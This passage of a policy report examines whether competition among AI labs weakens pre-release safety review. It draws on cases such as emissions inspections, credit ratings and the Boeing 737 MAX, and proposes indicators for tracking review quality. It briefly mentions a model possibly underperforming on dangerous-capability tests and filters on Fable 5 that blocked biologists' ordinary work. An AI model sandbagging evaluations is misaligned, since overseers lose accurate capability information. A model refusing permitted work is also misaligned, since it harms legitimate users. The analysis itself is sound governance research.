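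It would therefore be safer for an industry standards body to write tests than to set a pace. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could become the basis for such a body. Anthropic has also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The technique behind the Fable suspension would probably have scored low on the first two criteria. That result would suit Anthropic, but a scale agreed in advance would still have given the government a better basis for its decision than it seems to have had.

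Standards bodies can get into legal trouble too, especially when incumbents use them against a cheaper product. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with about 230 recruits, who helped vote down approval of plastic conduit. The companies said plastic was a fire risk. A jury awarded a plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the largest steel conduit producer. If OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a standard that open-weight models could never meet, DeepSeek's American distributors might bring a similar case.

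A legally required waiting period would avoid most of the antitrust risk, because companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with each other to delay. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, which US antitrust law generally allows. Until one passes, each company can slow down on its own and hope that its rivals follow.

### Incumbents, auditors and outsiders

The companies asking for regulation are the ones most able to afford it. The coalition behind the September letter warned that a framework shared only with the largest labs could entrench them, and both *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* and *Fable's Return and Fallout* discuss the danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. Labs can't prepare if they don't know what the government will ask for, and small labs have less money to keep them going while they wait to find out.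 Open-weight models are most at risk, because a rule requiring companies to withdraw a model on demand would effectively ban them.

The laws in force are less open to this criticism. California's revenue threshold exempts most small developers, and large ones mainly have to write documents. The criticism applies much more to secret standards and case-by-case approval, which give a real advantage to large companies with good Washington offices.

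Auditors can be captured too, because an AI company chooses and pays its auditor, who will want to work for it again next year. Outside testers already worry about staying on good terms with the companies that give them access, even when they aren't paid. The Accord has none of the usual precautions from other industries where companies pay their own auditors, such as a limit on how long a company can keep the same one.

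Companies that follow the rules may also lose business to those that don't. When Fable 5 became unavailable, developers rushed to replace it, in some cases with cheaper Chinese models. None of the Chinese companies signed the Accord. The EU's rules apply to any company that sells in Europe and cover the most powerful open-weight models, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

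How much an outsider gains by ignoring a rule depends on the rule. Ignoring a duty to publish a report gains it little, because publishing costs almost nothing in sales. It could gain a great deal by ignoring a 90-day wait, which would be longer than the seven weeks for which the best model typically leads. The rules that would most protect the substance of review are therefore the hardest for one country to impose alone. A shorter wait, or one limited to the most dangerous models, would lose less business. Rivals that release sooner than the law allows would still be a few months behind in ability, at least if the gap between open-weight and closed models stays the same.

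### Lawsuits, insurers and buyers

Lawsuits can make a rushed review expensive years later. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company had squeezed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch a day before a Google event. Whatever the outcome, companies now have to expect that a court could read their internal messages about launch dates. That gives them a reason to allow enough time for testing, but it could also lead staff to put fewer doubts in writing.

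Prosecutors may also encourage independent testing. On December 3, 2026, the Justice Department issued guidance on how it will judge the compliance programs of companies that develop or use AI. Officials singled out independent testing, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Prosecutors usually treat a company more leniently if it had a good compliance program before something went wrong. The guidance therefore gives companies a reason to use independent testing without requiring it, but only if they think they might face charges.

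Insurers could demand good tests before they cover a company, as they ask for sprinklers in a warehouse. So far, many seem more interested in avoiding the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, began offering them optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI, and insurers that use it have no reason to inspect that risk.

Business buyers can demand evidence before they sign a contract, and the market for this evidence is growing. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, a common audit of how companies protect customer data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular retesting suits products that change every few weeks. But both the tests and the buyers who ask for them focus on harm to the customer rather than catastrophic misuse.

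## What competition did to safety checks in other industries

The price war among AI companies is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on safety review, but economists have studied competition in other industries for decades. They found that it did the most consistent damage where drivers or companies could choose their inspectors. Where companies competed to sell products, safety got worse in some cases and better in others, and much seems to have depended on whether buyers could see quality.

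### Car inspections in New York and Sweden

Many US states require drivers to have their cars' emissions tested. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* counts 27 states that license several private firms to do this and 11 that run their own test sites. At a private garage, the driver pays for the test, wants a pass and can go somewhere else next year. The garage wants to keep the driver's repair business, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year. If it passes a car that pollutes too much, the harm falls mostly on other people, who breathe the exhaust.

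*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete on price. The study compared pass rates at stations with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), adjusting for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighborhood.

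Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means roughly one in every 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times as much effect as the average one.

Two findings suggest that the extra passes came from cheating and not from cleaner cars. Stations that test only their owner's fleet, such as a police department's cars, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not clearly change the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

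The most telling comparison is between older and newer cars, because New York's rules made the older ones easier to pass fraudulently. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing a car's computer, but this also resets the indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. New York allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and had practically no effect on the newer cars' rate. The stricter limit, though a fairly small change, seems to have removed the effect of competition.

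New stations responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that new stations lead the race to the bottom. But new stations with no rivals nearby were almost one point stricter than established stations. By the paper's estimates, a new station was more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals within two blocks, and few stations had that many.

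The study's main weakness is that stations weren't placed at random, so neighborhoods with many of them could differ in ways that the adjustments miss. The results for fleets and older cars make this explanation less likely. Supervision evidently didn't solve the problem. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, covering every station at least once, and suspended or revoked 175 licenses, but the pattern appears in data that include that year.

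The New York results don't show the effect of price competition, because the state fixed inspection prices. Bennett and colleagues suspected that this made matters worse, since stations had little to offer customers except leniency. The garages also did repairs and had an incentive to keep those customers. Sweden's system avoids both problems in principle, because inspection stations set their own prices and are not allowed to do repairs.

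Sweden had a state-owned monopoly on car inspections until July 2010, when the government let private firms in. By August 2015 the number of stations had grown from about 190 to 422. In a chapter of *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte 2018), Habte and Håkan Holm used all 22.5 million inspections from that period to compare each station with itself as new competitors opened nearby. One more competitor raised the pass rate by between 0.43 and 0.86 percentage points. About 71% of cars passed, so between one in 67 and one in 34 of the cars that would have failed now passed.

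That is proportionally at least as large as the effect in New York, though the comparison is rough because the two studies define a local market very differently. The result suggests that banning repairs and freeing prices do not remove the pressure to be lenient. But prices may have been less free than they look, because most stations belonged to chains that charged much the same everywhere, which left local managers little control over price.

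New stations may also open in places where people are buying newer cars, which would raise pass rates without any cheating. Habte and Holm tried to correct for this by using a town's population to predict how many stations it would have. This works only if population affects pass rates solely through the number of stations, which is debatable, since a growing town may also have richer drivers. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022), a peer-reviewed version of the study, reached the same conclusion.

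Habte also found in his thesis that stations with more rivals stayed open longer. Competition improved opening hours, which every customer could see, while inspections became more lenient.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. The issuer wants a high rating so it can borrow more cheaply, while investors want an accurate one.

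Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to compare what happened to the two older agencies' ratings across industries.

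As Fitch's share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was at the 25th percentile, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer investments. When Fitch's share was at the 75th percentile, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

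Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects that reputation to bring in business later. If a new rival will take some of that business anyway, honest ratings are worth less to the agency. Nobody finds out quickly that a rating was too generous, because defaults are rare and can come years later.

Accounting figures did not become worse at predicting default, which is evidence against the explanation that Fitch simply grew fastest in industries where companies were already hard to rate. Becker and Milbourn also predicted each industry's later Fitch share from its 1995 share, so that later events could not affect the prediction. But the 7.7 and 2.2 come from only one version of their analysis, and the default results cover only S&P.

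Later studies of credit ratings conflict. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined Fitch's market share and corporate bonds and found no link between that share and inflated ratings after adjusting for unobserved differences between industries. HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study of companies in many countries, in which Mingyi Hung, Shiheng Wang and colleagues found that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power. The case is therefore less settled than the 2011 paper alone suggests, and the vehicle tests are better evidence that checkers become lenient when they have to compete.

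### English hospitals with and without price competition

England's National Health Service (NHS) introduced competition between hospitals twice, under different pricing rules. Comparing the two periods is the closest thing in the literature to a test of whether price competition in particular harms safety.

In the 1990s, NHS purchasers negotiated prices with hospitals. They could see prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of care. *Competition and quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) measured quality by the share of heart attack patients who died. According to the 2003 working-paper version, it based its measure of competition on the number of other hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. Ministers introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. If competition affected death rates, the rates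 at hospitals with many neighbors should have changed relative to those at isolated hospitals when the policy changed.

Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates and shorter waits. The researchers infer that these hospitals cut aspects of quality that nobody was measuring while they improved the waiting times that purchasers could see.

In the 2000s, the government brought back hospital competition with fixed prices. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that hospitals would be paid only if they attracted patients, who would choose based on quality instead of price. Patients also received information on the quality and timeliness of care.

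*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how outcomes at 162 hospitals changed after this reform in areas where patients had several hospitals to choose from and areas where they had few. Patients in the more competitive areas became less likely to die and spent less time in the hospital, at the same cost. Carol Propper worked on both studies, so their opposite results are unlikely to reflect a researcher's fixed view of competition.

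The government changed the information that patients received as well as the prices, and NHS budgets grew quickly in the 2000s, so comparing the two periods can't show how much of the difference in deaths came from competing on price rather than quality. If the change in information accounts for most of that difference, AI companies could compete on price without harming review, provided customers could see how good each review was.

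Heart attacks are also a problematic measure of quality in either period, because an ambulance usually takes the patient to the nearest hospital, so these patients don't choose between hospitals. Researchers like the measure because this prevents a hospital from improving its figures by attracting healthier patients. But it doesn't explain how competition for planned operations would affect emergency care. Competition might lead to better management, which might improve the whole hospital, but that effect is less direct. In a review for the medical journal BMJ, Bevan and Skellern questioned whether the evidence on hospital competition supported the government's plans to extend it.

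### Airlines after deregulation

Before 1978, a federal board controlled air fares and routes in the United States. Airlines could not undercut each other, so they competed on service, and some may have spent more on safety than the rules required. The Cato Institute's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* describes the worry that fare competition could force airlines to cut this extra spending, for example by flying older planes or using less experienced pilots.

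After Congress ended controls on airline fares and routes, many airlines lost money or went bankrupt, but the accident rate kept falling, as it had before. This is the best-known counterexample to the idea that price wars make products dangerous, and a fair one. However, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to set safety standards and ground aircraft, so airlines that cut their margin of safety still had to meet a legal minimum.

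A falling trend in accidents also can't show what would have happened without deregulation. Aircraft and navigation improved throughout the period, and accidents might have fallen faster if airlines had been richer. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined the link between money and safety more directly by comparing 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. Airlines with lower profits had more accidents and near misses, and the link was strongest among the smaller carriers. This is consistent with airlines cutting safety spending when they are short of money, although bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents.

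BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports a later study by Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were far above or far below their targets. For every 10% that an airline's performance differed from its target, in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. Airlines close to their targets were therefore the most likely to have accidents, and for them a small saving could determine whether they hit the target. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously decide to cut safety spending to reach a target.

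Rose's and Madsen's results could both be right, since they cover different decades and measure financial pressure differently. Applied to AI, Rose's results suggest that review would be weakest at a small lab that is losing money, while Madsen's suggest watching a lab that can only just beat a rival's launch date or meet its financial targets for the quarter before a stock market listing.

Competition can also go along with better safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Workplace injuries cost employers money and disrupt their work, so even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to prevent them. This result is harder to extend to harms that fall on people outside the company.

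### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up.

The pressure on Boeing began in December 2010, when its rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet that used much less fuel. In the summer of 2011, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing, which had been considering an entirely new aircraft, chose instead to put new engines on the existing 737 because this would be faster and cheaper. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to compensate.

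*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, published by the US House transportation committee in September 2020, was the most critical of the official inquiries. It described heavy pressure to keep costs down and stay on schedule. Airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots in simulators, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. That gave Boeing a strong financial reason to treat the MCAS software as a minor feature. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing did not report this to the FAA.

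The FAA had too few specialists to examine everything, so it authorized Boeing employees to do much of the checking and approve parts of the design on its behalf. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had already found in October 2019 that the FAA did not fully understand MCAS, partly because it received information in fragments.

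The MAX passed every stage of a certification that took about five years, far longer than any AI review. But the people who could have stopped the plane did not have the facts they needed, so lack of time was not the whole problem. Something similar could happen if an AI company gave outside testers plenty of time with a model but didn't tell them about a worrying internal result.

The FAA's power to ground the plane didn't work well either. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

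In January 2020, however, an expert committee set up by the US transportation secretary concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process, that the process was sound overall, and that reviewing the MAX as a completely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The House report came from the House committee's Democratic majority, and the experts answered to the department that oversees the FAA, so neither group was neutral. Their conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can follow a process while withholding the information that would make it useful.

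Competition with Airbus clearly influenced Boeing's decisions, but Boeing's engineers might have made the same mistake on a relaxed schedule, and no inquiry could test that. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. The prospect of enormous losses didn't prevent the failure, which counts against the view that a large company will always protect itself by testing carefully.

### Deadlines for drug reviews

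Drug reviews in the US provide evidence about time pressure without competition between reviewers, because every drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can go on sale. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to reach most decisions by a deadline, originally 12 months for an ordinary application and 6 for a priority one.

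Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that FDA approvals bunched up in the last two months before the review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious type of warning.

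The estimates are very uncertain because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of withdrawal ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were eventually withdrawn, the withdrawal rate for the deadline approvals could be from under 3% to about 36%, with a central estimate of 10%.

Another possibility is that the deadline did no harm, and difficult drugs simply take longer to review and so end up near it. But difficult drugs should then also be common among those approved after the deadline, which Carpenter and colleagues included in their comparison group. FDA staff disputed the data and the finding in a letter to the same journal, and the researchers defended their conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline, and suggested in *The Complications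 of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that deadlines cut short the final stage of discussion. This supports the original result but is not an independent replication, because Carpenter led both studies.

The FDA has months to review a drug, and it can miss its deadline or reject the drug. If its reviews suffer at all when time runs short, an outside tester of an AI model with two weeks and no power over the launch date is in a much worse position.

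### Why famous disasters mislead

The 737 MAX comes up in almost every discussion of competition and safety because it crashed. If the same rushed program had produced a safe plane, hardly anyone would have investigated the promise to Southwest or the survey of Boeing's staff. Boeing's race with Airbus also produced the A320neo, which had no comparable disaster.

Suppose manufacturers develop 90 of every 100 new aircraft in a race against a rival, and racing has no effect on safety. Nine out of ten design disasters will still involve an aircraft developed in a race. An investigator who studies only the disasters will find competitive pressure nearly every time and may reasonably, but wrongly, blame it. To learn whether racing affects safety, the investigator would also have to include aircraft that had no disasters, and compare the disaster rate of those developed in a race with that of the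 few that weren't.

Disasters are also a poor guide to how often checks weaken, because a check can fail many times before anyone gets hurt. This problem would be extreme for catastrophic AI risks, because companies could weaken their reviews for years without a catastrophe.

The studies of car inspections, ratings, hospitals and drugs are much better in this respect because they include ordinary cases where nothing went wrong. They still aren't a random sample of industries. Environmental groups had warned for decades that private garages would pass dirty cars, which is partly why emissions testing attracted researchers. Papers that find competition corrupting an industry also tend to get more attention than papers that find no effect. The share of industries in which competition weakens checks is therefore probably lower than this list suggests.

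### Which cases AI resembles

The table compares the cases on four features. For the hospitals, airlines and Boeing, "checks" includes the company's own safety work.

| Case | Who pays the checker | Can buyers see quality? | Can a regulator stop the product? | Did checks weaken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | The driver | Drivers mostly want a pass | The state can suspend a station | Yes, slightly for each rival |
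| Swedish car inspections | The driver | Drivers mostly want a pass | The state supervises stations | Yes, slightly for each rival |
| Credit ratings | The company that issues the bond | Only slowly, through defaults | Regulators don't approve individual ratings | Probably, but disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Mostly the hospital itself | Waiting times yes, death rates hardly | Government ran the system | Probably: death rates were higher |
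| English hospitals, 2000s | The hospital and public inspectors | Better than before | Government ran the system | No, death rates fell |
| US airlines after 1978 | The airline and taxpayers | Hardly | Yes, the FAA | No overall sign, but less profitable airlines had more accidents |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly Boeing | Hardly | Yes, but late | Yes, by most accounts |
| US drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | Hardly | Yes, before sale | Probably near deadlines, but disputed |
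| Leading AI companies, 2026 | Mostly the company, with some public testing | Reliability partly, misuse tests hardly | In the EU and US, mainly after release | Less testing time, but more outside testers |

Paying for a check does not seem to corrupt it unless the payer can also choose who does the checking. Drug companies help fund the FDA but can't take an application to a more lenient agency, while drivers and bond issuers can look for a more lenient checker. AI companies have even more freedom than drivers because in most cases no law requires an outside test, so they can choose a different tester or do without one.

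AI safety review is organized most like Boeing's. In both, the company's own staff do most of the checking, know more than any outsider, and answer to managers with a launch date to meet. But the FAA could refuse to certify a plane. No American agency has a comparable standing power over AI models, though the government's suspension of Fable 5 shows that it can act without one.

AI review also shares the 1990s hospitals' problem of hidden quality, and the problem is worse in one respect. Hospital patients want good care even if they can't recognize it, but someone who buys an AI model may be better off with a weaker check, like a driver whose polluting car needs to pass an emissions test. The filters on Fable 5 blocked some biologists' ordinary work, and they might well prefer a rival model that had a less strict review. Customers could therefore push companies towards leniency even if every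 system card were clear.

Only two cases in the table, English hospitals in the 1990s and US airlines, had both strong price competition and good safety data, and their results conflict. The airlines had a regulator with firm minimum standards, while the hospitals largely lacked such standards for clinical quality. AI companies are closer to the hospitals in this respect, since most of the laws that bind them set no minimum standard for testing.

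The results for New York's newer cars are somewhat encouraging because competition had little effect once the test became harder to manipulate, even though stations had the same customers and rivals. AI companies could similarly fix their tests and thresholds before they see the results and have someone else check the final model. These measures would help less with the parts of review that depend on judgment, such as deciding whether a low score means the model is safe or was underperforming.

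For now, AI's outside testers have more work than they can handle, so they don't need to please any one company to stay in business. In this respect they are better protected than garages or rating agencies, although they still depend on AI companies for access. The White House Accord is about to create a paid market for auditors. More auditors would relieve the shortage, but if companies can choose freely among them, the experience of New York's garages suggests that audits could become more lenient as the number of auditors grows.

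## Indicators that show whether review is weakening

Researchers could identify lenient garages in New York because the state recorded every emissions test the same way. Nobody keeps a comparable record of AI safety reviews, but outsiders could build a rough one from system cards, company surveys and price lists. Eight of the ten indicators proposed here describe review, and two describe the competitive pressure on it.

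### Ten indicators

So that different people count the same releases, these indicators treat a release as major if the model scores higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index than every model the company had already offered to the public. The release date is the first day people can use the model without an invitation. An external tester counts only if someone names it publicly and it could send the model its own prompts before the release date.

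The last condition prevents a company from padding its list. When the Future of Life Institute asked who had tested Muse Spark, Meta named eight organizations, one more than had examined GPT-5.5. But Meta said the work of four of them included threat modeling and help with interpreting results, so it is unclear how many used the model themselves. The institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment and OpenAI a C+.

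| Indicator | Value to record |
|---|---|
| Access window | Calendar days on which each external tester could use the model before release; take the median tester, then the median major release |
| System-card delay | Days from release to the first public report of dangerous-capability tests, for every model with a new name; "none" if there is no report after 180 days |
| Outside testing | Share of major releases with at least one external tester |
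| Same version | Share of major releases in which the final dangerous-capability tests used the released model with its released safeguards |
| Tests before internal use | Share of major releases in which external testers finished before many teams at the company had the model for normal use |
| Weakened frameworks | New framework versions that two people, coding separately, both rate weaker on at least one of the five layers of review, per company-year |
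| Review-driven delays | Share of major releases that the company says it postponed or restricted because of a test result or unfinished testing |
| Staff per release | Full-time technical staff who mainly test models or safeguards before release, divided by major releases in the past 12 months |
| Flagship price | Change over 12 months in the cost of 1 million input, 1 million output and 10 million cached tokens on the company's most expensive public model |
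| Release interval | Median days between the company's major releases in the past 12 months |

The next table shows the source of each indicator and how a company could make it look better without improving review. For the two measures of pressure, "better" means a smaller price cut or a longer interval.

| Indicator | Source | Updated | Moves before or after a failure? | How to improve the number alone |
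|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access window | System cards, testers' reports, Future of Life Institute survey | Each release; survey about twice a year | Before | Give early access to a weak prototype, or cap queries |
| System-card delay | Company websites | Each release | Before | Publish a thin card on time |
| Outside testing | System cards, testers' reports | Each release | Before | Let one tester in for two days |
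| Same version | Survey, system cards | Each release; survey about twice a year | Before | Call late changes minor |
| Tests before internal use | Survey | About twice a year | Before | Describe wide internal use as "development access" |
| Weakened frameworks | Archived versions | Each revision | Before | Make vague promises from the start |
| Review-driven delays | Company announcements | Irregularly | Either | Blame an ordinary delay on safety |
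| Staff per release | Survey, if companies answer | About twice a year | Before | Move product staff to a team with "safety" in its name |
| Flagship price | Price lists | Each price change | Before | Keep the list price and offer private discounts |
| Release interval | Company announcements, Epoch AI's index | Each release | Before | Keep new models for internal use |

"Before" means the indicator could worsen before anyone gets hurt. Nobody has shown that any of these indicators predicts failures, because there have been too few failures to test them on.

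### What the numbers leave out

Any record of the access window's length should also include the depth of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels. At the lowest, testers can only send prompts and read the model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning. At the middle level, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At the highest, they have full access and can retrain the model. Each higher level also comes with more information from the company. If a tester's window shrinks from three weeks to two but its access rises a level, the review may not have become weaker.

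Current data on access windows are also too coarse. The Future of Life Institute asks companies only for their longest window and offers five bands as answers, so a cut from 21 days to 15 would not change a company's answer. The longest window can be much longer than the typical one. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

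Outside evaluators can test every model without anyone independent seeing how a company's safeguards work in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. Even when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could not query the model involved.

Safety staff per release would be one of the most useful indicators, but hardly anyone can calculate it yet. When the institute surveyed companies on how many technical staff their safety teams had, only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). The ratio matters more than the headcount. If a company goes from 60 testers and six major releases a year to 80 testers and ten releases, it has more testers but only eight per release instead of ten.

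People need a fixed checklist to code framework changes consistently. METR's list of common elements would work well because it includes when companies must run tests, who oversees the policy and how the company can change it. Coders should also include drafts. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A count that starts with the final version would miss this change and record no weakening at xAI.

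Review-driven delays are the hardest to interpret, because they could become rarer if models got safer or if reviewers lost power. Comparing them with test results helps. If more models cross danger thresholds while fewer releases are delayed or restricted, reviewers have probably lost influence. If threshold crossings fall along with delays and restrictions, the models may be less dangerous.

System-card delay is easy to interpret but may no longer vary much, since most large developers should have no delay under California's law. The number of later corrections to a card's safety results might be more informative, but counting them would penalize companies that admit mistakes.

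The flagship price indicator depends on the mix of tokens being priced. Anthropic's price cut for cached text in Fable 5.1 makes the basket in the table only 11% cheaper, a much smaller saving than coding agents got. Neither this indicator nor the release interval measures review, so they don't belong in an average with the other eight.

### Missing answers and small numbers

Companies leave many questions unanswered, and the missing values are unlikely to be random. Suppose three companies gave testers 5, 10 and 20 days with their models, and two others don't disclose how long they gave. The median of the known values is 10 days. But if the two undisclosed values were zero, the true median would be 5, and if both were above 20, it would be 20. The entry should therefore be "10 days, possibly 5 to 20".

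A company that doesn't disclose a review may still have done one. Partnership on AI's *A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices* observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have companies share information privately. If a company gave the US testing center more access but published less about it, public indicators would get worse while the review improved. "Not disclosed" is therefore worth recording separately from "no", along with how often each occurs.

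With so few releases, chance variation can also look like a trend. Suppose companies make 15 major releases every six months, and each has an 80% chance of going through outside testing. Even if that chance stays the same, the number of tested models will differ by at least two (13 percentage points) between consecutive half-years about half the time. A more convincing sign of weakening would be two indicators from different sources that both get worse for two half-years in a row.

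### The Future of Life Institute's index

Several organizations already rate AI companies, and the best known is the Future of Life Institute. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The indicators within an area had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, and kept the individual grades confidential.

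The area most relevant to review is risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests, outside testing and bug bounties. The table compares the July 2026 results with the December 2025 results from the Future of Life Institute's previous edition. Mistral is missing because it was added in 2026.

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
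|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D+ | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D | F |

Risk assessment grades fell at six of the eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, while the three leaders' overall scores barely changed. This decline may be the clearest warning in the index, and the overall scores don't show it. On the institute's scale, a B means robust assessments and a C means partial ones.

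It is harder to tell whether the reviews themselves got worse, because the experts graded newer models and one of the seven was new to the panel. If three experts grade an area and one lowers a B to a D, the average falls by about two-thirds of a point, almost as much as the drop from B to C+. The individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't check whether this happened. The experts did give substantive reasons for low grades, such as the lack of uplift trials.

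Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary.

The grade for safety frameworks is a poor measure of whether a company can still be made to stop. Anthropic's rose from C+ to B- in the same period, even though the company had dropped its pause commitment in February. The experts praised the new policy's detail and provision for outside reviews, and they were free to give those more weight than the lost commitment.

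Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own campaigns. Companies can earn credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and for answering the institute's survey. Neither has much to do with the quality of a particular review, but both belong to the information-sharing area, so they don't directly affect the risk assessment grades.

Whether a company answers the survey can also affect its score. Five companies answered the 2026 survey, but xAI, which had answered earlier ones, did not. xAI's score fell by almost half, and the missing answers may account for some of the drop.

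The survey answers are more useful than the grades for tracking review, because anyone can compare answers to the same question across editions. They still need checking. The institute writes that only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests came before or after internal use, but its appendix also contains an answer from Meta. The form lists older models, such as GPT-5, although several answers concern newer ones.

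### Ratings of transparency and written promises

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop alone doesn't show that companies became less open, because the 2025 index changed the questions, raised the standard for several of them, and scored a different set of companies.

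Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. This may explain part of the fall in scores, because companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and the researchers had to compile Anthropic's and Mistral's themselves in 2025. But some of the fall seems to reflect less disclosure, since Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped disclosing information it used to publish.

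The total score is a poor measure of safety review because only five of the 100 questions are in the section on risks. One of the five is whether a company names the outsiders who tested its model before release. A company that stopped disclosing all five would lose only five points, while Meta lost 29 in a year. IBM earned the top score, 95, partly by disclosing things such as data sources and computing use. The five risk answers alone are a better way to track review.

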